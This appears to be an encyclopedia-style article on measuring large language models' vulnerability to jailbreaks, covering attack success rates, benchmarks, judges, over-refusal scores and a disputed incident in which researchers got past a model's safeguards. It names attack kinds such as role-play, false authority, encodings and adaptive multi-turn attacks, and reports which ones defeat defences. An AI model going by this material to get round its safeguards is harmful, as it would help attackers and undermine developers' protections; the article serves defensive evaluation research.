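# Stress testing large language models for jailbreak vulnerability

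## What a jailbreak stress test measures

A large language model learns from a very large body of writing, and some of what it learns can help people do harm, for instance by writing malicious software. Developers add safeguards to keep that help from reaching users. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. In a stress test, testers systematically try to make the safeguards fail under stated conditions and count the failures. Stress testing is a quantitative form of red-teaming, the broader practice of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.

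### Safeguards and how they fail

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists the main safeguards as refusal training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further after its initial training on text, using human or AI judgements of its answers, until it declines certain categories of request. Filters and monitors are separate programs, often smaller models, that run alongside the main model and can block an exchange. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes measures that keep dangerous users from getting access and measures that keep the other defences effective as new attacks appear.

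Refusal training restricts what a model does but leaves much of its underlying ability in place, so a jailbreak only has to get the model to treat a harmful request as one to answer.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why jailbreaks work, and proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by continuing the text implausibly and failing to follow instructions. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. The researchers tested this explanation by using it to build new attacks, which they ran on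 GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models available at the time. At least one attack succeeded on each of 32 requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming. When the researchers replaced the active wording of an attack with neutral wording, it stopped working.

That is good evidence that the two ideas are useful to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what goes on inside a model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as insufficiently understood and called this account a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes the account as a starting point. Filters have a related weakness because most of them are also trained models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that such a model only approximates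 the boundary between what to allow and what to block, and an attacker can look for places where the approximation is wrong.

### From examples to rates

At first, evidence about jailbreaks consisted mostly of examples. People found them by trial and error after the release of ChatGPT and shared them on social media, and red-teaming inside companies produced similar examples. An example proves that a failure exists and gives the developer something to fix, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that researchers now routinely use attack success rates to compare systems, defences and attacks. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, published a method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks because it considers the results of ad hoc testing hard to defend. By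 December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, held reports on 78 models.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins with attack goals, which are the harmful requests an attacker wants answered, before anyone applies a jailbreak to them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, used 360 goals covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Outside experts reviewed half of the goals for whether they made technical sense and had any plausible innocent use. In chemistry and explosives, where the experts partly disagreed, the team checked that the models refused almost every goal when asked outright. This check matters because testers can't learn anything about jailbreaks from a goal that the model answers without one.

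Attackers usually assemble a jailbreak from several attack components, which are single techniques such as a role-play framing, a false claim of authority, or a translation into another language or code. FAR.AI calls these components primitives. Timm and colleagues collected 67 of them, which allow more than a hundred million valid combinations. That is too many to run, so they drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer specify another 500.

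The tester wraps the goal in the attack, sends it to the target, and records the response. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness.

Then a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and counted every on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. In 2026, Timm and colleagues used a stricter rule. A model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 1, and a success had to pass thresholds of 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance to the goal, and 0.5 for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A vague answer that complied with the request could therefore pass the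 2023 rule and fail the 2026 one. Judges also make mistakes, which can distort comparisons between models.

Each goal is scored one or zero. Testers add up the scores across goals, and can do so separately for each attack. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI requires it to work on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain. Other organisations use the term more loosely, for any technique that enables a wide range of harmful behaviour.

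### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals for which the judge records a success, under a stated rule for counting attempts. With $n$ goals $q_1, \dots, q_n$, one response $y_i$ to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i).$$

Many studies allow several attempts and count a goal as a success if any of them works. With up to $k$ attempts per goal, and $y_{it}$ as the response to attempt $t$ on goal $i$, the rate becomes

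$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le k\,\big].$$

As Chouldechova and colleagues observe, the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because the rate is the fraction of goals achieved, not the fraction of attacks that worked. A goal achieved in one of a hundred attempts adds as much to $\mathrm{ASR}_{100}$ as a goal achieved in every attempt.

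The counting rule can make a large difference. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety, a figure that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses to make the same point. The following example is an invented test with four goals of unequal difficulty.

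| Attack goal | Chance of success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | over 0.99 |
| D | 0.50 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Expected attack success rate | 15% | 44% | 66% |

The model and the attack are the same in every column. The rates for more attempts can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate in the left-hand column alone, because they depend on how the chance of success varies between goals. Putting the average chance, about 0.15, into the formula gives 81% for ten attempts. This is nearly double the true rate of 44%, because no attempt succeeds on goal A and extra successes on goal D don't raise the rate.

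Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models, at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three automated judges recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, even the judge that recorded the fewest successes found at least one on half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The model dates from 2023 and the result may not carry over to current systems, but it shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request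 every time.

The formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption and may do better or worse than the formula predicts.

### Four questions behind one number

People quote a success rate to answer at least four different questions: how often attacks succeed on average, whether any attack succeeds, how much effort the easiest successful attack takes, and how much harm results.

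A rate per attempt is the natural measure of average vulnerability. In a public challenge that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least. The totals shown beside those results give a low average, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but that still amounts to 157,308 breaks.

Someone who wants to know whether any attack succeeds cares about the second of those figures, because a single success proves that the safeguards can fail. This question concerns the worst case, the most damaging result that any attacker within the test's stated limits could get. A run of failed attacks proves only that this particular search found nothing, and judging how much reassurance it provides requires statistical theory. For current models, the yes-or-no answer may not be very informative anyway. Anthropic,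 the developer of the Claude models, concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for every provider at present. If that is right, the useful differences between models lie in how much effort a jailbreak takes and how much harm it allows.

The standard attack success rate doesn't account for effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the whole query budget, so two models with identical rates can differ greatly in how many queries they withstand. The paper proposes a score that gives a success less weight the more extra queries it took. FAR.AI instead estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

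A jailbreak's success is different from the harm it causes, as a very public case showed in June 2026. The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, with no unusual effect on what an attacker could do. A count of successful jailbreaks would include this episode, even though it added almost no danger by Anthropic's account. Anthropic is hardly a neutral party, however, and CNAS described the severity as contested during the dispute. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. In November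 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

### Who the attacker is

All four answers depend on the threat model, which states what counts as success, which goals the test covers, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. In Chouldechova and colleagues' formal version, the judge is a stand-in for the true criterion of success, and the list of goals is a sample of the requests that matter. A test can therefore go wrong because the judge is inaccurate or the sample is unrepresentative, even if every response is recorded faithfully.

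*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by access. Some can inspect a model's parameters and internal states, some see its outputs with their probabilities, and some see only the final text. An open-weight model gives every attacker full access, because anyone can download its parameters and control how it runs. Tests also differ in how much computing power and effort they assume. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal of computing power, to test whether a defence works at all, while FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort and searches at random. A model could therefore withstand FAR.AI's attacker and fail against Nasr and colleagues' attacker, and the two results would not conflict.

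Budget matters most when the attacker can learn. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker revises based on how the target responds or how its defence works. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The rate rose above 90% for most of them. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests varied and some of the defences protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. But the low rates in the original papers were clearly due in large part to weak attacks.

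Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because searching against a live target is too expensive to repeat across 1,500 combinations and hundreds of goals. FAR.AI therefore describes its results as "a floor", meaning that a model that resisted the tested attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

### Bare models and deployed systems

A test of a bare model measures only its refusal training. A test of a deployed system also covers the filters, monitors and anything else the developer has put around the model. Outsiders can normally access a closed model only through the deployed system, but an attacker can run an open-weight model without the filters.

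*Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced the safety index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker would face, but a poor way to compare refusal training, because the closed models have extra defences.

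Layered defenses also make it harder to define a successful jailbreak. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, so the user may still get an answer. Soon after the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting alone. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its separate classifiers. Whether such a claim counts depends on whether the threat model covers the model's refusals or the whole system's. Some layers act only after the model has responded. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to detect and shut down successful attacks, and a test that scores one response at a time does not measure that protection.

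A deployed system can also change between tests. Within weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often. An attack success rate does not count flagged harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and combines the two results, giving more weight to the refusals.

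## Benchmarks that score many models on fixed requests

A benchmark runs the same stress test on many models. Its designers fix the test's contents in advance so that differences in scores come from the models, not the test. They list harm categories, such as chemical weapons or fraud, and write attack goals for each. Then they choose the attacks to use for every goal, pick a judge, and decide how to turn the judge's verdicts into a ranking or a grade.

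Tests can be grouped by harm category (what could go wrong) and by attack category (how someone tries to cause it). A model can do well on some combinations of the two and badly on others, so its final score depends on how many tests the designers include for each combination.

### The 2024 benchmarks and their successors

Much of current practice goes back to three benchmarks from 2024. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences on a shared list of 510 harmful requests, at a time when research teams often chose their own requests and judges. JailbreakBench offered 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and a public archive of jailbreaks. StrongREJECT concentrated on the judge and found that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or useless answers, so it scored how specific and convincing an answer was as well as whether the model refused.

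Developers were slow to adopt shared tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models as of March 2024. The paper reports results for 24 models on five benchmarks, including HarmBench.

Researchers still use the 2024 request lists. A large comparison from May 2026 takes its goals from HarmBench, and a study from October 2026 uses JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Newer benchmarks mainly add private requests, harmless counterparts and finer scores. Artificial Analysis launched an index in December 2026 that combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial test. Gray Swan writes its own requests and keeps them private. It has tested 54 models for resistance to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.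 In the chemical test, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons wanted to separate the effect of a jailbreak from a model's ordinary safety. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the result, version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The test starts with 1,200 requests in 12 harm categories, taken from the consortium's general safety benchmark. Each model answers them as written. A program then rewrites every request using each attack in the set, and the model answers again. The same judge marks all the answers as violating the safety standard or not. The safe rate is the share that do not violate it, and

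$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

The team tested 39 open-weight text models and 5 open-weight models that also accept images, and reported the results anonymously. Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% for the text models and from 83.25% to 57.98% for the models that accept images, though the team tried only two attacks on the latter.

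Models also receive grades based on how often they violate the standard compared with a reference model. On MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, "Good" covers violation rates between 7.7% and 23.1%, and "Poor" starts at 46.3%. Under attack, 35 of the 39 text models dropped at least one grade, and none scored above Good.

The gap is hard to interpret without the safe rates before and under attack. A model that refused everything would have a gap of zero, and so would a model that always gave a harmful answer, attacked or not. In MLCommons's results, sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories (6.4 points) but also the lowest safe rate both before the attacks (59.28%) and under them (52.87%).

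The size of the gap also depends on which attacks are in the set. Goel and colleagues point out that the two strongest attacks had a large effect while the weakest had almost none. Because every attack counts equally, adding more weak ones would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. The team tested the judge by applying the attacks to a sample of 921 items with known answers. It passed 17.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. If it had flagged harmless responses to plain requests at the same rate, even a perfectly safe model could have scored no more than 70.3% on those requests, but the average model scored 79.89%. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, the judge must have been more accurate on plain requests than on attacked ones, and its mistakes probably account for part of the gap between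 the two scores.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If the true safe rate under attack were 81%, a judge with those error rates would report

$$0.81 \times 0.703 + 0.19 \times 0.171 \approx 0.60,$$

which is the score the benchmark actually recorded. So the corrected score under attack is about as high as the uncorrected score without one. This doesn't show that the attacks had no effect, because the score without attack needs correcting too, and the judge's error rates on plain requests are unknown. But 19.8 points is not a dependable estimate of how much safety the models lost.

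MLCommons later became more cautious about such results. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* had promised a version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with public leaderboards and a better judge. In February 2026 the consortium published version 0.7, which contains a classification of attacks and a testing method but no scores, and which MLCommons says is not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had checked the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, and that publishing comparisons without this check could mislead people. Their classification sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each prompt to exactly one category, so that future versions can sample attacks evenly. In June 2026 MLCommons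 still listed version 0.5 as its jailbreak benchmark.

### Security Cube: more measures than the success rate

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and finds that 20 of them judge attacks by success rate alone. Its alternative, Security Cube, has separate measures for attacks, defences and judges. Some of these measures count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

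| What it evaluates | Measure | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Success rate | Share of attempts that the judge counts as successful |
| Attack | Stability | Standard deviation of success over repeated trials; lower is more stable |
| Attack | Transfer (two measures) | Success on a second model of prompts made for a first, on its own and divided by success on the first |
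| Attack | Concentration | Sum of the squares of each model's share of the attack's total success |
| Attack | Depth of disruption | Distance between the model's internal states for successful and failed prompts |
| Attack | Overhead | Tokens and time used |
| Defence | Success rate | $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ and $\alpha_d$ are the attack success rates without and with the defence |
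| Defence | Utility | Change in performance on ordinary tasks |
| Defence | Overhead | Extra tokens, time and memory |
| Judge | Reliability and cost | Difference from human verdicts, agreement between judges, and tokens used |

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's o1-mini (16.8%), followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%). They succeeded most often against a small Mistral model from 2023 (61.9%), and almost as often against Qwen3-235B (61.8%), one of the newest models in the study. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are much more robust than older ones, but differences between developers fit the results at least as well as differences in age.

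The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1% for an attack that mutates ready-made templates to 79.5% for one that disguises the request as another task. A benchmark that used only the first attack would have made the model look almost invulnerable.

Most of the attacks worked on a range of models. With ten models, the concentration measure is 0.1 if an attack succeeds equally often on all of them, and 1 if it succeeds on only one. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16. An attack that worked equally well on about six models and failed on the rest would score 0.16 (1/0.16 ≈ 6).

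No attack came first on every measure. The one with the highest average success rate, 66.6%, was also the least stable. The most stable attack used about 444,000 tokens per goal on a small Llama model. The lowest token count was about 900, for an attack that still averaged a 54.6% success rate across the ten models. An attack that fails every time counts as perfectly stable, so a high stability score does not show that an attack works.

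Xu and colleagues tested the five defences on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The defences were a safety reminder in the model's standing instructions, a filter model, a classifier that reads the target's internal states, a second model that rewrites answers, and additional training. The classifier did best, cutting the success rate of 11 attacks by at least 96% on both models. But it cut the success rate of an attack spread over several conversation turns by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other, and it was similarly weak against an attack that uses other languages.

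Most of the defences barely affected accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. That is a limited test of usefulness, because a defence could have no effect on arithmetic accuracy and still block a student's question about chemistry.

### Counting wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on most jailbreak benchmarks, so a developer could improve a model's results by making it refuse more. A benchmark needs some harmless requests to show whether the model refuses those too.

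Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 adversarial requests with a harmless request on a similar subject. For example, if the adversarial request asks for a plan to commit a crime, the harmless one might ask about the history of a crime. The Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses.

The Average Risk Score covers the adversarial requests. For each of these, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains information that someone could use to do harm. Three AI judges answer the questions, and the majority decides. If $b_{ij}$ is 1 when the majority answers yes to question $j$ about response $i$, and 0 otherwise, then with $m_i$ questions for response $i$ and $n$ responses,

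$$\text{Average Risk Score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} b_{ij}.$$

The ranking dates from September 2025, so its models are well behind the current ones, but it shows why the second score is necessary.

| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
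| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place because their risk scores are within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost three times as many harmless requests. A model that refuses more harmless requests isn't always safer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more of them than o3 and still had a worse risk score. One weakness of the test is that its three judges, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also in the ranking.

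Scale AI ranks models by risk and shows the refusal score beside it. A combined index such as Artificial Analysis's is easier to read, but its formula sets how many wrongful refusals to accept for a given reduction in risk. A hospital and a children's homework service would probably accept different numbers.

### Binary, graded and continuous scores

Most benchmarks use a binary score, which counts each answer as either a successful attack or a failed one. FORTRESS uses a graded score, which gives partial credit. Suppose one model answers a quarter of the harmful requests completely and refuses the rest, while another leaks a quarter of the harmful content in every answer. Both average 25 out of 100 on a graded scale. A binary judge that requires at least half of the harmful content gives the first model a success rate of 25% and the second a rate of zero. Publishing the whole distribution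 of grades would reveal the second model's leaks and distinguish it from the first.

Either way, the judge sees only the answers that the model happened to give. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, look at answers that it could have given. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For each request, the researchers take the 100 likeliest first tokens, force the model to begin with each in turn, and let it finish the answer 100 times. A judge marks every answer as harmful or not. The risk of an opening $v$ for request $x$, written $h_x(v)$, is the share of its continuations that are harmful, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Weighting each opening by the probability $\pi(v \mid x)$ that the model would choose it gives the overall risk for the request:

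$$\mathrm{DHS}(x) = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x)\, h_x(v).$$

The name stands for Distributional Harmfulness Score. If the sum covered every possible opening, it would equal the ordinary expected success rate for a single answer. The separate values of $h_x(v)$ provide the new information by showing which openings carry the risk.

Zhou and Wang applied the method to three open-weight models and JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. They selected the requests for which the most likely opening never led to a harmful answer in 100 tries when the request was asked without any jailbreak. At least one of the other 99 openings led to a harmful answer at least half the time for 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8.

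The risk in ordinary use is lower than these figures suggest, because a model may almost never begin an answer with one of the risky openings. Gemma 4 had the highest share of hidden risk, but its overall risk on plain requests averaged only about 3.5%. The risky openings matter more when an attacker can control how the answer begins, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

The method can also show whether a particular kind of defence could work. The researchers lowered the probability of risky openings and measured the remaining risk, using the strongest of nine attacks for each request. The average risk fell from about 44% to 6% on Qwen 3.8, but only from 98% to 89% on Gemma 3, because about 93% of Gemma 3's openings under attack were high-risk, leaving few safe ones to switch to. An ordinary success rate would have shown that Gemma 3 was weaker, but not that this defence would hardly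 help it.

The extra detail requires up to 10,000 answers per request and access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many closed models. The method still relies on a binary judge, here a version of Qwen 3.8, one of the three models under test. For now, it is better suited to diagnosing a few models than to ranking dozens.

### What fixed tests do well, and what inflates their scores

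A fixed test is easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same requests before and after an update to see whether the safeguards have become weaker. A benchmark also scores every model with the same judge and counting rule, which often differ between papers. Because the attacks already exist, testing another model takes little extra work. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests cover 54 models, whereas FAR.AI's leaderboard of jailbreak costs launched with four.

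A high failure rate on such a test is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate is harder to interpret because developers can prepare for attacks they know. For example, now that Anthropic has a classifier for the technique in the Amazon report, Fable 5 would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark built around that technique, even if it were vulnerable to other attacks.

The Security Cube results are consistent with this kind of patching. An older attack guided by token probabilities succeeded on more than 90% of goals against several models, but on none against Qwen2.5-Max. An attack using several turns of conversation still succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max 73% of the time. The developer may have fixed the better-known weakness without making the model generally robust, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

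Training can also inflate scores by teaching a model to refuse a benchmark's particular requests. HarmBench's requests have been public since early 2024, so newer models may have learned to refuse them. Xu and colleagues ran two additional experiments to check this and concluded that exposure to HarmBench could not by itself explain the improvement in newer models, which leaves open the possibility that it explains some of the improvement.

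Regularly replacing the attacks would keep a benchmark from becoming outdated, but it would also make results difficult to compare over time. Maple and colleagues point out that an apparent improvement may just mean that the new attacks are easier. They also warn that widely publicised techniques, such as role-play, tend to dominate informal collections, and developers are most likely to have seen these techniques.

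Many testers therefore keep at least part of their material secret. Scale AI holds back a private set of requests, and MLCommons doesn't disclose its attacks or the papers they came from. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on a test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are sensible or the attacks are effective. MLCommons' material is not completely secret, either. The requests in its version 0.5 came from a public practice set, and it describes the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tests so that they can fix the weaknesses. If they do, their scores on the same attacks will rise, but a new attack may work as well as before.

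## Audits of when two success rates can be compared

Outside a shared benchmark, people compare success rates from papers that may use different requests, attacks and judges. A single paper also sometimes compares rates calculated in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined several well-known jailbreak studies and concluded that many such comparisons don't support the claims based on them.

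### What a comparison requires

The team starts with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, doctors have to infer something about future patients, and three-year survival has to be a sensible thing to compare. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be unfair, however many patients took part.

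An attack success rate is also an estimate of something. Behind it is the chance that an attack achieves a goal under a given threat model, which consists of a true criterion of success $s$, a distribution $D$ of the goals that matter, and conditions such as the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts. If the attacker gets one response $y$ to each goal $q$, this chance is

$$a = \Pr_{q \sim D}\big[s(q, y) = 1\big].$$

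A real test uses a judge in place of $s$ and a list of goals in place of $D$. Comparing two rates therefore makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the team calls conceptual coherence, and each rate accurately estimates its own probability, which it calls measurement validity. A bigger sample or a significance test deals only with chance variation, so neither can make a comparison valid if it fails either condition.

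### One response against 392

The team's main example is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023), which introduced an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for an established one that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

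The established attack ran for 500 steps on each goal, and then the target model gave one response to the final string. For the new attack, the researchers collected 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded only that one. The established attack's success rate of 0.31 therefore estimates the chance that a single response succeeds, while the new attack's 0.89 roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 does.

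With that many attempts, even a very weak attack looks strong. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. If every goal had the same chance and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.56% per response would be enough to score 0.89.

The two figures can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the older attack as successful if any of 392 of its 500 strings worked. Their sampling experiment on Llama 2 also casts doubt on the explanation for the new attack's high score, since most of the gain came from combining random settings with many attempts, and little from the settings alone.

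*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, by Chu and colleagues (2024), has a similar problem with its baseline. It compares 17 jailbreaks on eight models and gives each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal, but tries the plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, plain requests scored 0.31 and the strongest jailbreak scored 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, they got 0.83, while most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6.

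The 0.83 should be read with some caution, because it comes from a different judge than the 0.88 and a temperature of 2.0 makes a model's text unusually random. The judge also has more chances to make a mistake when it grades 50 responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would credit an attack with 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, even if every attempt had failed. But the jailbreaks in the original study had about as many chances to benefit from such mistakes. A researcher who allows a new jailbreak 50 attempts should at least show that it works better than making the plain request 50 times.

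### Different rates with the same name

Papers leave other things unclear besides the number of attempts. Some test an attack on the goals used to develop it, and others on new goals. Some allow a different attack for each goal, and others require one attack to work on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that report each of the following quantities simply as an "attack success rate".

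| Counting rule | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| One response | Chance that a single response succeeds |
| Any of $K$ responses | Chance that at least one of $K$ responses to the same input succeeds |
| Any of several settings | Chance that the target model gives a successful response under at least one setting |
| Any of several attacks | Chance that at least one attack in a set achieves the goal |
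| Best single attack, new goals | Success rate of the strongest attack on goals that played no part in its development |
| Best single attack, same goals | Success rate of the strongest attack on the goals that served to develop or select it |

The label "Top-1" does not show whether two success rates can be compared, because Chu and colleagues use it when each goal can have its own attack, while another well-known paper uses it for the best single attack.

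Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how far apart these quantities can be. Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers usually report the best result. Let $x_{iv}$ be 1 if setting $v$ succeeds on goal $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ goals,

$$\text{Best} = \max_v \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{iv}, \qquad \text{Union Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_v x_{iv}.$$

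Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one setting achieves, so it can never be lower than the best single result. The researchers also define a Variant Sensitivity Measure,

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best} - \text{Mean}}{\text{Best}},$$

where the mean covers all the settings tested. It is zero if every setting works equally well and close to one if the best result is far from typical.

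Two attacks were tested on 100 HarmBench requests. In the rewriting attack, a second model revises the request in response to the target model's answers. The encoding attack teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code.

| Attack and target | Settings | Mean | Best | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
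| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

A developer who saw only the 17% success rate for Llama 3.1 8B would not know that the same attack succeeds on 43% of the requests with other settings.

Maple and colleagues accept that an attack's best result is worth reporting, since attackers will use whatever works best, but point out that an attacker can also switch settings when one fails. The best result can also mislead researchers who compare attacks. An attack with a best result of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages only 16%, while one with a best result of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%.

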